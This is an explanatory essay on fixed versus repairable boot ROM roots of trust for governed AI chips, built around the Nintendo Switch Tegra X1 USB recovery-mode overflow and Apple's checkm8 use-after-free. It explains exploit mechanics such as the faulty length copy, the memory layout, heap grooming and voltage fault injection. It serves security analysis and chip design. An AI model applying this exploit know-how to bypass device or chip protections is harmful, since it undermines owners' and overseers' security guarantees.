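# Unpatchable boot ROM flaws and the choice between fixed and repairable roots of trust in AI chips

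## What a boot ROM does and why it cannot be changed

A boot ROM is the first code a processor runs after power-on. It sits in read-only memory inside the chip and mainly finds the next piece of software, checks that the maker has approved it, and starts it. Phones, game consoles and server chips all start this way. The factory builds the boot ROM into the silicon, so nobody can rewrite it afterward. This is meant to stop attackers from altering the code, but it also stops the maker from fixing it, so a programming mistake lasts as long as the chip does. Nvidia shipped such a mistake in the Tegra X1, the processor of the Nintendo Switch, and Apple shipped one, exploited by checkm8, in several generations of iPhone. Designers of chips that must withstand attack therefore have to decide how much code to put in the boot ROM.

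### From power-on to a running system

When a chip powers on, its working memory holds nothing useful and no operating system is running. The processor's circuitry fetches the first instruction from a fixed address in the boot ROM. *PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence from there. The boot ROM switches on enough hardware to reach the device's storage, typically flash memory, which keeps its contents without power but which software can rewrite. It finds the next program in flash, copies it into working memory and checks its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the processor jumps to the new program, which checks and starts the next one in the same way, and so on up to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Engineers call this sequence the chain of trust.

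A signature is a number that the maker calculates from a piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs a device's hardware) and a secret signing key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce one without the signing key. To check firmware, the chip therefore needs a copy of the public key that an attacker cannot replace, but it needs no secret of its own.

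According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, an iPhone's boot ROM contains the public key of Apple's root certificate authority and uses it to check iBoot, the bootloader. iBoot then checks and runs the kernel. On devices with an A9 or earlier processor, the boot ROM loads one more stage before iBoot. The cellular modem and the Secure Enclave, a separate processor for sensitive data, check their own software, so a single phone has several boot chains.

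The chain can also start in a separate chip. Frazelle explains in *Securing the Boot Process* that Google's Titan holds the rest of the server in reset while it runs code from its boot ROM, checks its own firmware and then checks the host machine's firmware. The main processor starts only after these checks.

### Why nothing checks the first code

Each stage in the boot chain checks the next one, but no stage runs before the boot ROM to check it. A designer could add a program to do so, but that program would then run first and go unchecked itself. The unchecked first component is called the root of trust, and everything else on the chip relies on its correct behaviour. The draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), which NIST, the US standards agency, issued in final form a year later (NIST, 2018), calls such a component trusted because "its misbehavior cannot be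 detected". Calling it trusted means only that other components depend on it, whatever the quality of its code.

An attack on personal computers illustrates how complete the dependence is. Many PCs keep a record of what they have booted. Each stage computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next stage and sends it to a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module or TPM. The TPM does not overwrite its register with the new measurement. It combines the two:

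new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. A program that runs late in the boot cannot erase what earlier stages recorded, because the only way to arrive at a given value is to submit the same measurements in the same order. The code that sends the first measurement is not constrained in this way, because it starts from a known value and can submit the fingerprints of genuine firmware while the machine runs something else. *BootKeeper* (Chevalier, Cristalli and colleagues, 2019) describes how Butterworth and colleagues did this with a 51-byte change to the first code of a PC. The TPM then held a record of genuine boot firmware that was not there. An attestation, which is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the firmware it has loaded, would then carry a valid signature over a false record.

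A self-test that covers the ROM, such as the one Titan runs, can show that the bits are the ones the factory put there, but not that the program they encode is correct. Zhang and colleagues write that secure boot needs first code that is "inherently trustworthy, or at worst buggy but non-malicious". The allowance for bugs looks too generous, because the maker's good intentions do not protect against an attacker who can reach the bug from outside.

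### Mask ROM, fuses and chip revisions

A chip can hold its root of trust in two kinds of permanent memory. One is mask ROM, named after the photomasks, the stencils a factory uses to print circuits onto silicon. The printed pattern stores the code, so every chip made from the same masks carries the same code. To change even one instruction, the maker must alter the masks and produce a new version of the chip, called a chip revision, while chips already made keep the old code.

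Fuses are one-time programmable bits. The chip maker or device maker sets them after fabrication by permanently altering a tiny element on the chip, so chips made from the same masks can carry different data. Makers use fuses for keys, for settings such as whether the chip checks signatures, for counters that block outdated firmware, and in some designs for small corrections to the ROM. Intel's Boot Guard, which checks PC firmware, depends on fuses that store the firmware's public key during manufacturing. Frazelle notes that nobody can disable Boot Guard once the manufacturer has enabled it.

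Fuses take up space, so designers often store a hash of the public key instead of the full key, for example 256 bits instead of 2,048. As Regenscheid describes the check, the full public key arrives with the firmware, and the chip hashes it. The chip uses the key to verify the signature only if this hash matches the stored one.

Both the boot code and the key it relies on must be unchangeable. MITRE's *CWE-1326*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, gives the example of a chip that stores its boot code in ROM but the hash of its public key in flash. An attacker who rewrites the hash can make the unmodified boot ROM accept the attacker's firmware. A memory labelled "ROM" can also be writable. MITRE reproduces part of a flawed chip design from a 2019 hacking contest, in which the boot ROM circuit had a working write input. Anything that could drive that input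 could replace the root of trust. The fix was to remove the write path.

### Recovery mode

The flash on a new circuit board is blank, so the boot ROM needs another way to load code on the production line. The same need arises later if an interrupted update or a failing memory chip destroys the next boot stage. In both cases, recovery mode lets the boot ROM accept signed code over a cable, usually USB. Nvidia calls this mode RCM on its Tegra chips, and Apple calls it DFU, for Device Firmware Upgrade. (Apple uses the name "Recovery mode" for a later fallback that iBoot provides.) A user can also force an iPhone into DFU with a combination of buttons during reset.

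Regenscheid advises makers to protect the means of recovery independently of the running firmware, so that an attack that corrupts the firmware does not also destroy the way to repair it. Mask ROM provides this protection better than any rewritable memory could, which is a good argument for putting the recovery function there.

But receiving files over USB requires a communications stack inside the most trusted code on the chip. The boot ROM has to answer requests from the connected computer, set aside memory for incoming data and reassemble the file from small packets, all before it has a complete file whose signature it could check. Anyone who connects a computer over USB can therefore send arbitrary data to code that controls the whole chip.

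Todesco (2019) explains in *The One Weird Trick SecureROM Hates*, a conference talk, that Apple's boot ROM checked the signatures of images that arrived over DFU on every device, even the original iPhone, which did not check the images in its own storage. The vulnerability was in the USB code that runs before this check. The Tegra X1 flaw was also in USB code, in that chip's recovery mode. Chevalier and colleagues, who worked on PC firmware, ruled out attacks that inject code into the first boot stage while it runs, because they assumed that this stage takes no user input. That assumption does not hold for a boot ROM with a recovery mode.

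### What immutability protects against, and what it costs

Early PCs had no immutable root, because they kept their first code in a flash chip on the motherboard. Zhang and colleagues describe the chip's write protection as poor, and researchers repeatedly used the update procedure to plant code there. After decades of such attacks, most designers moved the first code into ROM on the processor. Flash attracts attackers because, as Frazelle points out, malicious code in a PC's firmware flash survives even if the user wipes the operating system or installs a new hard drive. Malware cannot write to a boot ROM, so every power-on starts from the factory's original code. An attacker who controls the operating system may still be able to alter later stages in flash, but an altered stage will fail its signature check.

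Immutability also limits the damage from a stolen signing key. The thief can sign a malicious bootloader that the boot ROM will accept, but cannot rewrite the boot ROM. How much this helps depends on how the maker has arranged its keys. Regenscheid says that any use of signatures needs a plan for a compromised key, and mentions two options, a hierarchy of keys or an update that replaces the stored public key. A public key in mask ROM cannot be replaced, which leaves the hierarchy, in which the root key signs only certificates for working keys and otherwise stays offline. If a thief gets the root key, a chip with a single key in its ROM has no remedy.

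A third protection is against government orders to weaken a device's security. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a weakened version of the iPhone's operating system, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused. The demand was technically feasible only because Apple can replace the operating system on phones it has already sold. But "not even Apple" can overwrite the boot ROM, according to 9to5Mac, so an order to change it could affect only future chips. A government could still order changes to any later stage that the maker can sign with its key.

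MITRE's *CWE-1310* states that makers can never fix vulnerabilities in ROM code on systems already in use, unless the design includes a way to patch the ROM. Without one, the owner has to replace the device or live with the flaw. MITRE recommends building in a patch mechanism. Such a mechanism can reduce the amount of unpatchable code, but MITRE rates its effectiveness as only moderate, partly because some of the code that verifies the patches must itself remain unpatchable.

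Making part of a boot system unchangeable also doesn't make the system correct. In 2018 Trammell Hudson described a way to run unsigned firmware on PCs with Boot Guard, which, as Frazelle says, defeated Boot Guard's whole purpose. The attack worked even though the public key was in fuses, where no attacker could change it.

### Two meanings of "immutable"

So far "immutable" has meant that the memory physically cannot change, but standards often use the word more loosely. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, requires the first measuring code in a PC to be immutable in its *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), but adds that this code "cannot be changed except by manufacturer-controlled means". Chevalier and colleagues read an earlier specification from the same group as allowing only an approved agent, using an approved method, to modify the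 code. They add that most PC firmware meets the requirement through signed updates. Only some recent machines, such as those with Boot Guard or HP's Sure Start, meet it with hardware that keeps the code fixed.

For a designer, these are nearly opposite choices. If "immutable" means "changeable by the maker", the maker can repair the root in the field, but anyone who steals the signing key can rewrite it, and a court can order the maker to do so. Malware can also persist there if the update routine has a bug. Chevalier and colleagues cite two research teams that found such bugs in vendors' signed-update code and used them to install malicious firmware.

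Under NIST's definition, written by Regenscheid, code is immutable if nobody can change it in the field through the mechanisms the manufacturer intended, though the manufacturer may still change it with service tools connected directly to the device. HCD iTC's *HCD0010* (2024), a ruling from the group that writes certification rules for printers and similar office machines, adopted this definition word for word. A certificate for an "immutable root of trust" can therefore cover either mask ROM or memory that a technician can rewrite with service tools. One MITRE entry recommends both memory that permits no further writes and secure patching of ROM. Anyone specifying a chip would do better to state who can change the code, with what equipment, and on whose authority than to call it "immutable".

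Those details matter most for a governed chip, an AI chip with built-in functions that report on or limit its use on behalf of someone other than its owner. The owner may be the attacker, and has physical access to the chip. They can plug a cable into its recovery port or attach laboratory equipment to its power supply, and they have a strong reason to obtain any service tool that can rewrite the root. Much of the guidance on secure boot assumes a less serious threat. Chevalier and colleagues assume an attacker without physical access. Zhang and colleagues allow physical access but exclude fault injection against the boot ROM, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or clock so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. Regenscheid treats the owner as the party who normally authorises updates, and the guideline does not cover the extra physical measures needed against rogue administrators.

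## How the Tegra X1 boot ROM in the Nintendo Switch was broken

The Switch is meant to run only software that Nintendo has approved, but some owners want to run pirated games or their own programs. They have physical access to the console, as the owner of a governed chip would, so the Switch is a fair test of how well a boot ROM resists attacks by the device's owner.

The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017, and in April 2018 two groups published ways to run any code on it. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018), a report from the hacking project ReSwitched, calls its method Fusée Gelée. The other method appears in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, by the console-hacking group fail0verflow. Both exploit the same flaw in the boot ROM of the console's Nvidia Tegra X1 chip. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), the entry in the US vulnerability database, classes the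 flaw as a buffer overflow in recovery mode. The chip writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next.

### The faulty line

When someone plugs a device into a computer over USB, the computer (the "host") first sends it control requests, which may identify the device, read its current configuration or check whether one of its channels is working. Every control request has a 16-bit length field, which gives the most data the host will accept in reply, up to 65,535 bytes. Under the USB standard, the device sends that amount or the amount it has, whichever is less.

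Temkin worked from a copy of the boot ROM extracted from a Tegra X1 and reconstructed its logic from the machine code. The error is in the reply to a request for the status of an endpoint, which is USB's name for a single channel. The status is two bytes long. Much simplified, the code did this:

```
requested = length field in the host's request    (0 to 65,535)
available = 2                                     (the status is two bytes)

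faulty rule:    size = requested
correct rule:   size = the lesser of requested and available

copy "size" bytes, beginning at the status, into the USB buffer
```

The programmers evidently knew that the size should be the true length of the reply, because the same routine sets it correctly a few lines earlier, when it handles a request for the status of the whole device. A few lines after the faulty code, the routine compares the size with the amount the host requested and shortens the reply if the host asked for less. In the faulty case this check has no effect, because both numbers come from the host. It also runs after the copy that does the damage. Temkin found the same mistake in the replies to two other standard requests.

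The symptom is visible over an ordinary USB connection. A compliant device answers the status request with two bytes, while an affected Tegra sends a much longer reply that includes whatever was next to the status in memory. Nvidia would have caught the mistake before freezing the code if it had sent each standard request with an excessive length and counted the bytes in the reply. fail0verflow called the bug "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it by now".

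### How the copy reached the stack

The boot ROM's memory layout made an overlong reply more serious than a modest leak of data. The danger involved the stack, the region where a processor keeps temporary values. Whenever one routine calls another, the processor also stores a return address there, which tells it where to resume when the called routine finishes. If an attacker can overwrite a return address, the processor will jump to wherever the attacker chooses.

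Replies to the host pass through two buffers, which the USB controller reads and writes by direct memory access (DMA), meaning without going through the processor. The layout on the Tegra X1 was as follows, with addresses in hexadecimal (base 16):

| Address | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0x40005000 | lower USB buffer |
| 0x40009000 | upper USB buffer |
| just below 0x40010000 | stack |
| 0x40010000 and above | software arriving over the cable |

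The stack grows downward from 0x40010000, but a copy runs upward. A copy that starts in a USB buffer and goes on too long therefore climbs toward the stack. To span it completely, the copy has to cover the distance from the start of the buffer to the stack's upper end:

upper buffer: 0x40010000 − 0x40009000 = 0x7000 = 28,672 bytes

lower buffer: 0x40010000 − 0x40005000 = 0xB000 = 45,056 bytes

Both distances are well within the 65,535 bytes that the host could request. The chip alternates between the two buffers, and the attack works from either.

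Overwriting the stack with random data would only crash the chip. To take control, the attacker has to choose that data, which the memory layout also makes possible. The copy starts reading at the two-byte status, a temporary value stored on the stack. It then reads past the end of the stack at 0x40010000 and into the region above, where recovery mode puts the software sent by the host. Reading and writing advance at the same pace, so by the time the writes that began in the USB buffer reach the stack, the copy is reading from well inside the attacker's upload, which can be as large as 196,608 bytes.

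Recovery mode on a Tegra accepts only signed commands, but as in any recovery mode, the boot ROM has to receive an upload before it can check the signature. The Tegra design added two avoidable risks. It stored the unverified upload right next to the stack, and it kept answering control requests while the upload was still coming in. The faulty copy could therefore run after the attacker's data was in memory but before the signature check, so the attack worked even though the cryptography was sound.

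Temkin also noticed that the chip could use one DMA buffer for an upload and a control request at the same time. This second bug could disrupt recovery mode but gave an attacker no advantage, because both operations already carried untrusted data.

### The missing defences

Operating systems have standard ways to limit the harm from overflows of this kind, and Temkin lists three that the boot ROM lacked. A stack canary is a value that the program places next to a return address and checks before using the address. An overflow that reaches the address will usually change the canary first, and the program can then stop. Memory protection marks regions as readable, writable or executable, so the processor does not run instructions from a region meant for data. Without it, the Tegra's processor could run code from the stack and from every buffer the attacker could fill. Address randomisation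 moves code and data to different places at each start, so an attacker cannot know in advance which address to write.

Temkin suggests that the designers left out canaries to reduce complexity and save space, since both the ROM and the working memory available at this stage are small. This is a plausible guess about Nvidia's reasons, which the report qualifies with "ostensibly". Every defence also adds code to the ROM that can't be changed after the chip is made.

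The three defences might not all have stopped this attack. The bug that overwrites memory also sends memory back to the host, so an attacker could have used a smaller overlong request to read a canary or a randomised address before writing anything. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (Lu, 2022) mentions a similar case, in which a version of the exploit tool for older Tegra chips worked out the right addresses from a leaked piece of the stack. Memory protection would probably have helped most, because knowing an address does not make the data there executable, though attackers can sometimes get around it by stringing together fragments of code already in the ROM. A single comparison to limit the length of the copy would have prevented the overflow.

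### What control at this point was worth

The boot ROM runs on a small processor, the Boot and Power Management Processor, before the main processor cores start. Its last task is to apply what Temkin calls lock-outs, which stop all later software, even Nintendo's own, from reading the protected parts of the ROM and the fuses that hold secret keys. The exploit takes over before the ROM applies the lock-outs, so an attacker could read the keys, copy the ROM and start any program on the main cores at the highest level of privilege.

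An attacker can keep using a stolen key after the chip loses power, even though any code they were running on the chip is lost. If a governed chip stored its attestation key in fuses that were readable at this stage, its owner could extract the key once and then sign false reports on an ordinary computer, with the chip switched off.

The attack ran entirely in working memory, so it left no trace, but the owner had to repeat it over USB at every start. iPhone hackers call this a "tethered" jailbreak. fail0verflow pointed out that an owner could use the exploit to start Linux from a memory card, switch off, and later start Nintendo's system normally. Because the normal boot sequence keeps no record of earlier boots, the use of the exploit was "completely undetectable to existing software" as long as nobody had changed the console's internal storage.

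Nintendo could still catch people who did more than that. Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable* predicted that the company would look for altered consoles when they signed in to its servers and ban them from online play, as it had done to owners of pirated games on the earlier 3DS. Such a ban works only on owners who want the online service. The prediction is consistent with fail0verflow's account, because a server can detect a modified copy of Nintendo's system or an illegitimate game, but not other software that the owner runs offline if the console connects only with the genuine system.

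OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-6242* (2018), a vulnerability listing, rates the flaw's severity as medium (6.8 out of 10) and still shows no fix or workaround from the vendor. The score is presumably no higher because an attacker needs physical access to the USB port. Lowering it for that reason makes sense for a phone or tablet, where the usual worry is a remote attacker or a thief, but not for a device that must resist its owner. Anyone who relies on published severity scores to judge a governed chip's root of trust will therefore tend to underrate this kind of flaw.

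### Independent discoveries and an early leak

Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a list kept by Switch hackers, dates the discovery to January 2018 and credits fail0verflow and a hacker called shuffle2 with finding the flaw first. It also lists Temkin with ReSwitched, two individuals (naehrwert and hexkyz), a team of three and "many others" as independent discoverers. At least five groups or individuals therefore found the same bug separately, all within about four months if Switchbrew's date is right.

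People may have exploited the boot ROM even earlier. Packet Storm suggests that a similar exploit led to the discovery in September 2017 of how to unlock a copy of *NES Golf* hidden on every Switch. If so, that exploit probably used a different bug. According to plutooo in *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, two hackers had extracted one of the console's root keys in 2017 through another mistake in the same ROM, in the code that wakes the chip from sleep. fail0verflow wrote that the ROM had many bugs, several of which had been found by more than one person.

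The group fail0verflow reported the flaw to Google, because many Android devices use Tegra chips, and allowed 90 days before publishing. That period was due to end on April 25, 2018, so the group must have reported the flaw around January 25. Temkin informed Nvidia, which passed the report on to its customers, including Nintendo. Temkin agreed to wait until June 15 to publish unless another group published first. A third group, Team Xecuter, planned to sell its own version of the exploit. TechCrunch reported that it had been advertising a hardware attack on the Switch for months.

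On April 23, somebody released the bug anonymously, two days before fail0verflow's deadline and more than seven weeks before Temkin's. Temkin then published the full report, and fail0verflow released its exploit soon after. In The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), Temkin explained that secrecy stops protecting users once someone has shared an unpatchable exploit, even in underground circles, and that the public is then better off knowing the details because malicious people can develop the exploit further. Temkin also objected to Team Xecuter's support for piracy and its attempt to profit from keeping the information to a few people.

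Nvidia acknowledged the flaw in a security notice. Nintendo told TechCrunch, "We have nothing to announce on this topic."

A disclosure window usually gives the maker time to distribute a fix before attackers learn of the bug. TechCrunch thought it made little difference here, because no update could repair a console already sold. The time was still valuable for consoles in production, because the factory could correct new ones. But such a flaw may not stay secret for long. After someone reports it in confidence, the maker has only until another person finds it, and several other people found the one in the Switch.

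### The consoles already sold

Packet Storm put the number of vulnerable consoles at more than 14.8 million, a figure that was nearly four months old. GamesBeat's *Nintendo Switch has sold nearly 18 million consoles, crushing 14 million target* says 14.86 million had been sold by December 31, 2017. Nintendo's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2018) give 17.79 million by March 31, 2018, about three weeks before the leak. According to fail0verflow, every Switch in existence at the time of the leak was vulnerable and would remain so.

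Atmosphère's *Fusée* (2018), part of the documentation for a custom Switch system, reports that consoles corrected at the factory with Tegra's fuse-based ROM patches, on which the exploit failed, were on sale as of June 2018. By June 30 total sales had reached 19.67 million, according to Nintendo Life's *Nintendo has sold 19.67 million Switch consoles to date* (2018). The number of permanently vulnerable consoles is therefore probably between 18 and 20 million. It could be somewhat higher, since shops may have kept selling older stock after the corrected consoles appeared.

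Nintendo sold about 4.8 million consoles in the first half of 2018, most of them after fail0verflow reported the flaw to Google in January. Many of those consoles had no doubt left the factory by then. A boot ROM flaw keeps reaching new buyers for months after its discovery, because production lines, warehouses and shops are full of chips that contain it.

Temkin proposed no solution for the consoles already in people's homes, because the factory had permanently closed access to the patch fuses when it prepared each console for sale. Temkin could only suggest telling owners, so that they could move to other devices. Open-RT's *Fusée Gelée*, documentation from another hobbyist project, says the only remedy was to recall and replace the hardware.

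Temkin nonetheless defended the decision to close the fuses. In an explanation quoted by Kotaku Australia, she called the ROM's immutability "actually a good thing in terms of security". If the chip accepted ROM patches after sale, anyone with a powerful enough exploit could write their own and permanently bypass the boot checks. Because the ROM could not be changed, owners of a vulnerable Switch had to repeat the attack at every start.

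### Nintendo's attempt to start again from a second processor

In November 2018 Nintendo tried to secure the consoles it had already sold by releasing firmware 6.2.0, which used the TSEC to restart the chain of trust partway through the boot. The TSEC is a separate security processor in the Tegra X1 with its own protected memory, secure boot and secret keys. It can also write to the memory of the processor that runs the boot ROM.

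In the new sequence, as plutooo describes it, the boot ROM and the next bootloader ran as before. The TSEC then reset the boot processor, decrypted another bootloader and restarted the processor from that bootloader. An attacker who had taken over through the USB flaw lost control at the reset. The update also replaced the keys that hackers had already extracted.

Hackers could not skip the new step because, as vbe0201 explains in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret*, the rest of the system needed keys that only the genuine TSEC firmware would produce. Altering the firmware changed the keys, so they had to run it exactly as Nintendo supplied it, and it ended by handing control to Nintendo's bootloader. plutooo thought this would have been the greatest comeback in the history of video game security if the TSEC's secure boot had not had so many flaws of its own.

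In one of those flaws, a signed part of the TSEC firmware copied a block of data into memory using a length taken from an unverified table. An attacker who supplied a false length could overwrite the TSEC's stack, much as an overlong USB request overwrote the boot ROM's. Because the faulty code was firmware, Nintendo could have shipped a corrected version. But the TSEC could not reject old versions, so an attacker could always load the flawed one, whose signature was still valid. According to Switchbrew, only a hardware revision could revoke it. The same list records that hackers had published another weakness in this piece of firmware on April 29, 2018, more than six months before Nintendo based the new boot sequence on it.

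plutooo later obtained the TSEC's own root keys by fault injection. The Tegra's main processor can lower the chip's supply voltage to save power, and the USB flaw had already put that processor under the attacker's control. At a slightly reduced voltage the TSEC made errors in its encryption, and the errors revealed the keys. The TSEC had separate memory and separate secrets, but it drew its power from a supply that the compromised processor could adjust. A designer who counts on a second processor as a fallback should check for shared resources of this kind, including clocks and power, before assuming that the two can fail independently.

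### Other devices with the same ROM

The Switch was the best-known device affected, but Temkin believed the flaw was present in every Tegra chip released before the 2016 Tegra X2. TechCrunch also names Nvidia's Shield tablet and Google's Pixel C among the affected devices. The X2 later turned out to have a different unpatchable flaw in its USB recovery mode, as Katze reports in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*.

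How much the flaw mattered depended on how the chip was used. Toradex, which makes computer modules for other companies to build into their products, listed four affected product lines in *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018). It planned no action and said the flaw was relevant only to customers who used secure boot. If a customer lets the chip run any software, there is no signature check for an attacker to bypass.

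The flaw helped some owners. Lu had disabled a 2015 Shield TV, Nvidia's media player, by installing an outdated configuration file. Recovery mode is meant for this situation, but it accepted only software signed with the manufacturer's key, so in practice only Nvidia could repair the device. Other owners could only suggest returning it to the shop, but Lu had got it second-hand from a friend. Lu used the boot ROM flaw to get past the signature check and restored Nvidia's own software. On the Switch, too, many of the people interested in the exploit wanted to back up their saved games, which Nintendo did not allow. When a manufacturer reserves repair and backup for itself, people with harmless aims have a reason to look for the same flaws as people with harmful aims, and both groups can use the tools that result.

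In 2019 a researcher found a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra bootloader, the stage that runs just after the boot ROM. The bootloader loaded the next program into memory without checking the destination address. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* quotes the researcher as saying that the flaw "completely defeats secure boot even on latest firmware". The Switch was not affected because it uses a different bootloader, but the researcher believed that every other Tegra device released up to then was. The flaw was about as serious as the USB bug and came from an equally basic programming error. But because the bootloader was in rewritable memory, Nvidia could release an update to fix devices already sold.

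## How checkm8 broke Apple's boot ROM

On September 27, 2019, a programmer known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit that takes over an iPhone's boot ROM through USB. It works on devices with Apple's A5 to A11 chips, including every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). The Register's *Got a pre-A12 iPhone?* (2019) quotes axi0mX's announcement of a "permanent unpatchable bootrom exploit for hundreds of millions of iOS devices". The iPhone Wiki's *checkm8 Exploit* also lists Apple TVs, early Apple Watches and the T2, Apple's security chip for Macs, as vulnerable. According to *Tethered jailbreaks are back*, an analysis posted the same day by the security firm Trail of Bits, checkm8 was the first published iPhone boot ROM exploit since 2010.

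As on the Tegra X1, the flaw was in the USB code of recovery mode (DFU), and an attacker could reach it before any signature check. But most of the affected Apple devices also contain a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the user's encryption keys and has its own boot ROM. checkm8 did not break the Secure Enclave, so Apple still had one processor on the chip that it could trust and update.

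### A pointer that outlived its buffer

In DFU, a computer sends the device a replacement bootloader over USB. For each piece, the computer first sends a short message giving the length, then the data in packets of at most 64 bytes. The boot ROM collects the packets in a 2,048-byte buffer, which it allocates when DFU starts. Because a piece arrives in many packets, the USB code must track where the next one belongs. It stores the buffer's address in a global pointer, a variable that holds a memory address and keeps its value until some part of the program changes it.

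A technical analysis on Habr, a Russian site for programmers, follows these steps in the boot ROM of an iPhone 7. When a piece is complete, the ROM copies it out of the buffer and resets the pointer. When DFU ends, the ROM frees the buffer so other parts of the program can use the memory. If the uploaded software is invalid or the computer cancels the process, DFU starts again and allocates a new buffer.

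The bug occurs when the computer announces a piece of data and then cancels DFU before sending all of it. The ROM frees the buffer but keeps the pointer to it, because it resets the pointer only when a transfer completes. The next DFU session therefore starts with the old pointer, as if the transfer were still in progress. If the computer then sends data, the ROM writes it to the freed memory, even if that memory now holds something else. This kind of bug is called a use-after-free.

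| Event | Buffer | Pointer |
|---|---|---|
| DFU starts | allocated at address A | empty |
| The computer announces a piece of data | at A | A |
| The computer cancels DFU before the piece is complete | freed | still A |
| DFU starts again | allocated again, at A or elsewhere | still A |
| The computer sends more data | unchanged | the ROM writes the data to A |

The code needed one more instruction to clear the pointer when it freed the buffer. Ordinary use would not have exposed the bug because, as Todesco notes, the USB software on most computers will not leave a transfer half finished. To find the bug, a tester would have had to break the rules of USB on purpose.

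### Why attackers needed a second bug

Even a tester who did so would have seen no crash or other problem on most of the affected chips. The boot ROM does the same things in the same order whenever it starts DFU, so the new buffer normally gets the same address as the old one. The outdated pointer then happens to point to the new buffer, and data written through it does no harm.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to get the new buffer allocated at a different address and something valuable placed at the old one. That is difficult because the ROM normally frees all the memory from one DFU session before it starts the next. axi0mX found a way using a second bug, a memory leak, in which a program fails to free memory it no longer needs. When the USB code shuts down, it closes any waiting requests. For some of them, it creates an empty packet to mark the end of the reply, but because the connection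 is already closing, it never sends or frees the packet. Each leaked packet occupies only 48 bytes, but it stays in memory when the next session starts.

The ROM places each new item in the smallest free gap that fits it, so an attacker can influence where the next session's data goes by leaving old data on either side of a gap. The outdated pointer then leads to an area where the USB code keeps records of waiting requests. Each record contains the address of a function that the processor will run when the request finishes. The attacker uses the pointer to overwrite that address, and the processor jumps to a location the attacker chose.

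On the A8 and A9, cancelling DFU leaks a different and more useful record, which makes the use-after-free exploitable without this preparation. On the A7, the leak affects every waiting request, so the attacker can't place leftovers selectively and has to fill almost all of the available memory instead.

A reviewer could easily have dismissed either bug. The outdated pointer had no visible effect on most chips, and the leak wasted a few dozen bytes in a program that runs only briefly before handing over to another. Makers of updatable software can reasonably rank bugs by the harm each does alone and leave the minor ones for later. A boot ROM can't be changed after the chip is made, so its maker has to fix minor bugs before then, or at least check what each would allow in combination with another.

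checkm8 also gives some evidence on the defences that were missing from the Tegra X1. The iPhone 7's boot ROM did have memory protection, but the exploit switched it off by calling a series of functions already in the ROM. This was feasible because those functions are at the same addresses on every iPhone 7. The analysts on Habr could even simulate the ROM's memory allocations on an ordinary computer and predict where each item would land. The regularity that had hidden the bug also made the exploit reliable. Address randomisation would have made both steps harder, though by how much is difficult to say.

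### How Apple's repair revealed the flaw

axi0mX did not find the use-after-free by studying the boot ROM. In the summer of 2018, Apple was releasing test versions of iOS 12, each with a new version of iBoot, the bootloader that the ROM starts. axi0mX compared versions of iBoot and saw that Apple had repaired a use-after-free in its USB code. Security researchers often compare a program before and after an update in this way, because the changes show them what was wrong with the old version. Usually they learn about a flaw that users can remove by installing the update.

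Apple had used the same USB code in iBoot and the boot ROM. iBoot has its own USB recovery function, and the boot ROM is in effect a smaller version of iBoot, built from most of the same system code. When Apple repaired the faulty code in iBoot, the same code remained in the ROM of every iPhone model introduced between 2011 and 2017, where Apple could not repair it. The update protected iBoot, but attackers could learn from it where to look in the ROM.

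"The patch is easy to find," axi0mX wrote, "but the vulnerability is not trivial to exploit on most devices." Still, axi0mX thought it likely that at least a couple of other researchers had also used the patch to work out an exploit. If any of them kept an exploit secret, the public cannot know how long they had been using it. A hacker called littlelailo had found the flaw independently in March and published a description on the day checkm8 came out.

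Sharing code also helped attackers when the source code of iBoot leaked in February 2018, with the programmers' names for variables and functions. Source code is far easier to understand than the machine code in a chip, and the analysts on Habr used the leak to check their reading of the ROM. A maker that relies on keeping its boot ROM secret is therefore exposed to a leak of any program built from the same code, since that would disclose much of the ROM as well.

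Apple probably knew about the problem in the ROM before it released the repaired iBoot. checkm8 does not work on the A12, which went on sale in the iPhone XS in September 2018. To have enough chips by then, Apple must have finalized the A12's masks well before the summer, so it had already corrected at least one of the two bugs in the new ROM. It might have done so by chance while rewriting the code. Apple did not respond when The Register asked about checkm8.

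Apple probably could not have avoided revealing the flaw once both the boot ROM and iBoot contained it. Leaving iBoot unrepaired would have exposed new phones, whose ROM was sound, to a similar attack one stage later. Apple could have hidden the repair in a larger rewrite, but researchers who compare versions would probably have found it eventually. If the ROM had used separate USB code, repairing iBoot would have revealed nothing about the ROM, but Apple would have had a second program to write and check.

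Apple had more than a year between the repair and the release of checkm8, and it seems to have made little use of it. In September 2019 it was still selling the iPhone 8 and some iPads and iPods with the flawed ROM. Trail of Bits did not expect corrected versions of these devices, because Apple had not corrected the iPhone 4 after the boot ROM exploit of 2010. Apple's first software defence for the older phones came a year after checkm8. A maker that finds a bug in updatable boot code should search its ROMs for the same code before it releases the repair, and should assume that the release will make the ROM flaw public. It should ship any mitigation for the older chips with the repair.

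### What an attacker could do with the main processor

Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, who described checkm8 for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, stress the flaw's limits. An attacker has to connect the device to a computer and put it into DFU, and any changes to the running software disappear at the next restart. The three scored the flaw's severity at 5.6 out of 10, lower than the Tegra flaw's 6.8, and the only certain remedy they knew of was to replace the device. As on the Switch, having to connect the device and losing changes at restart would hardly hinder its owner.

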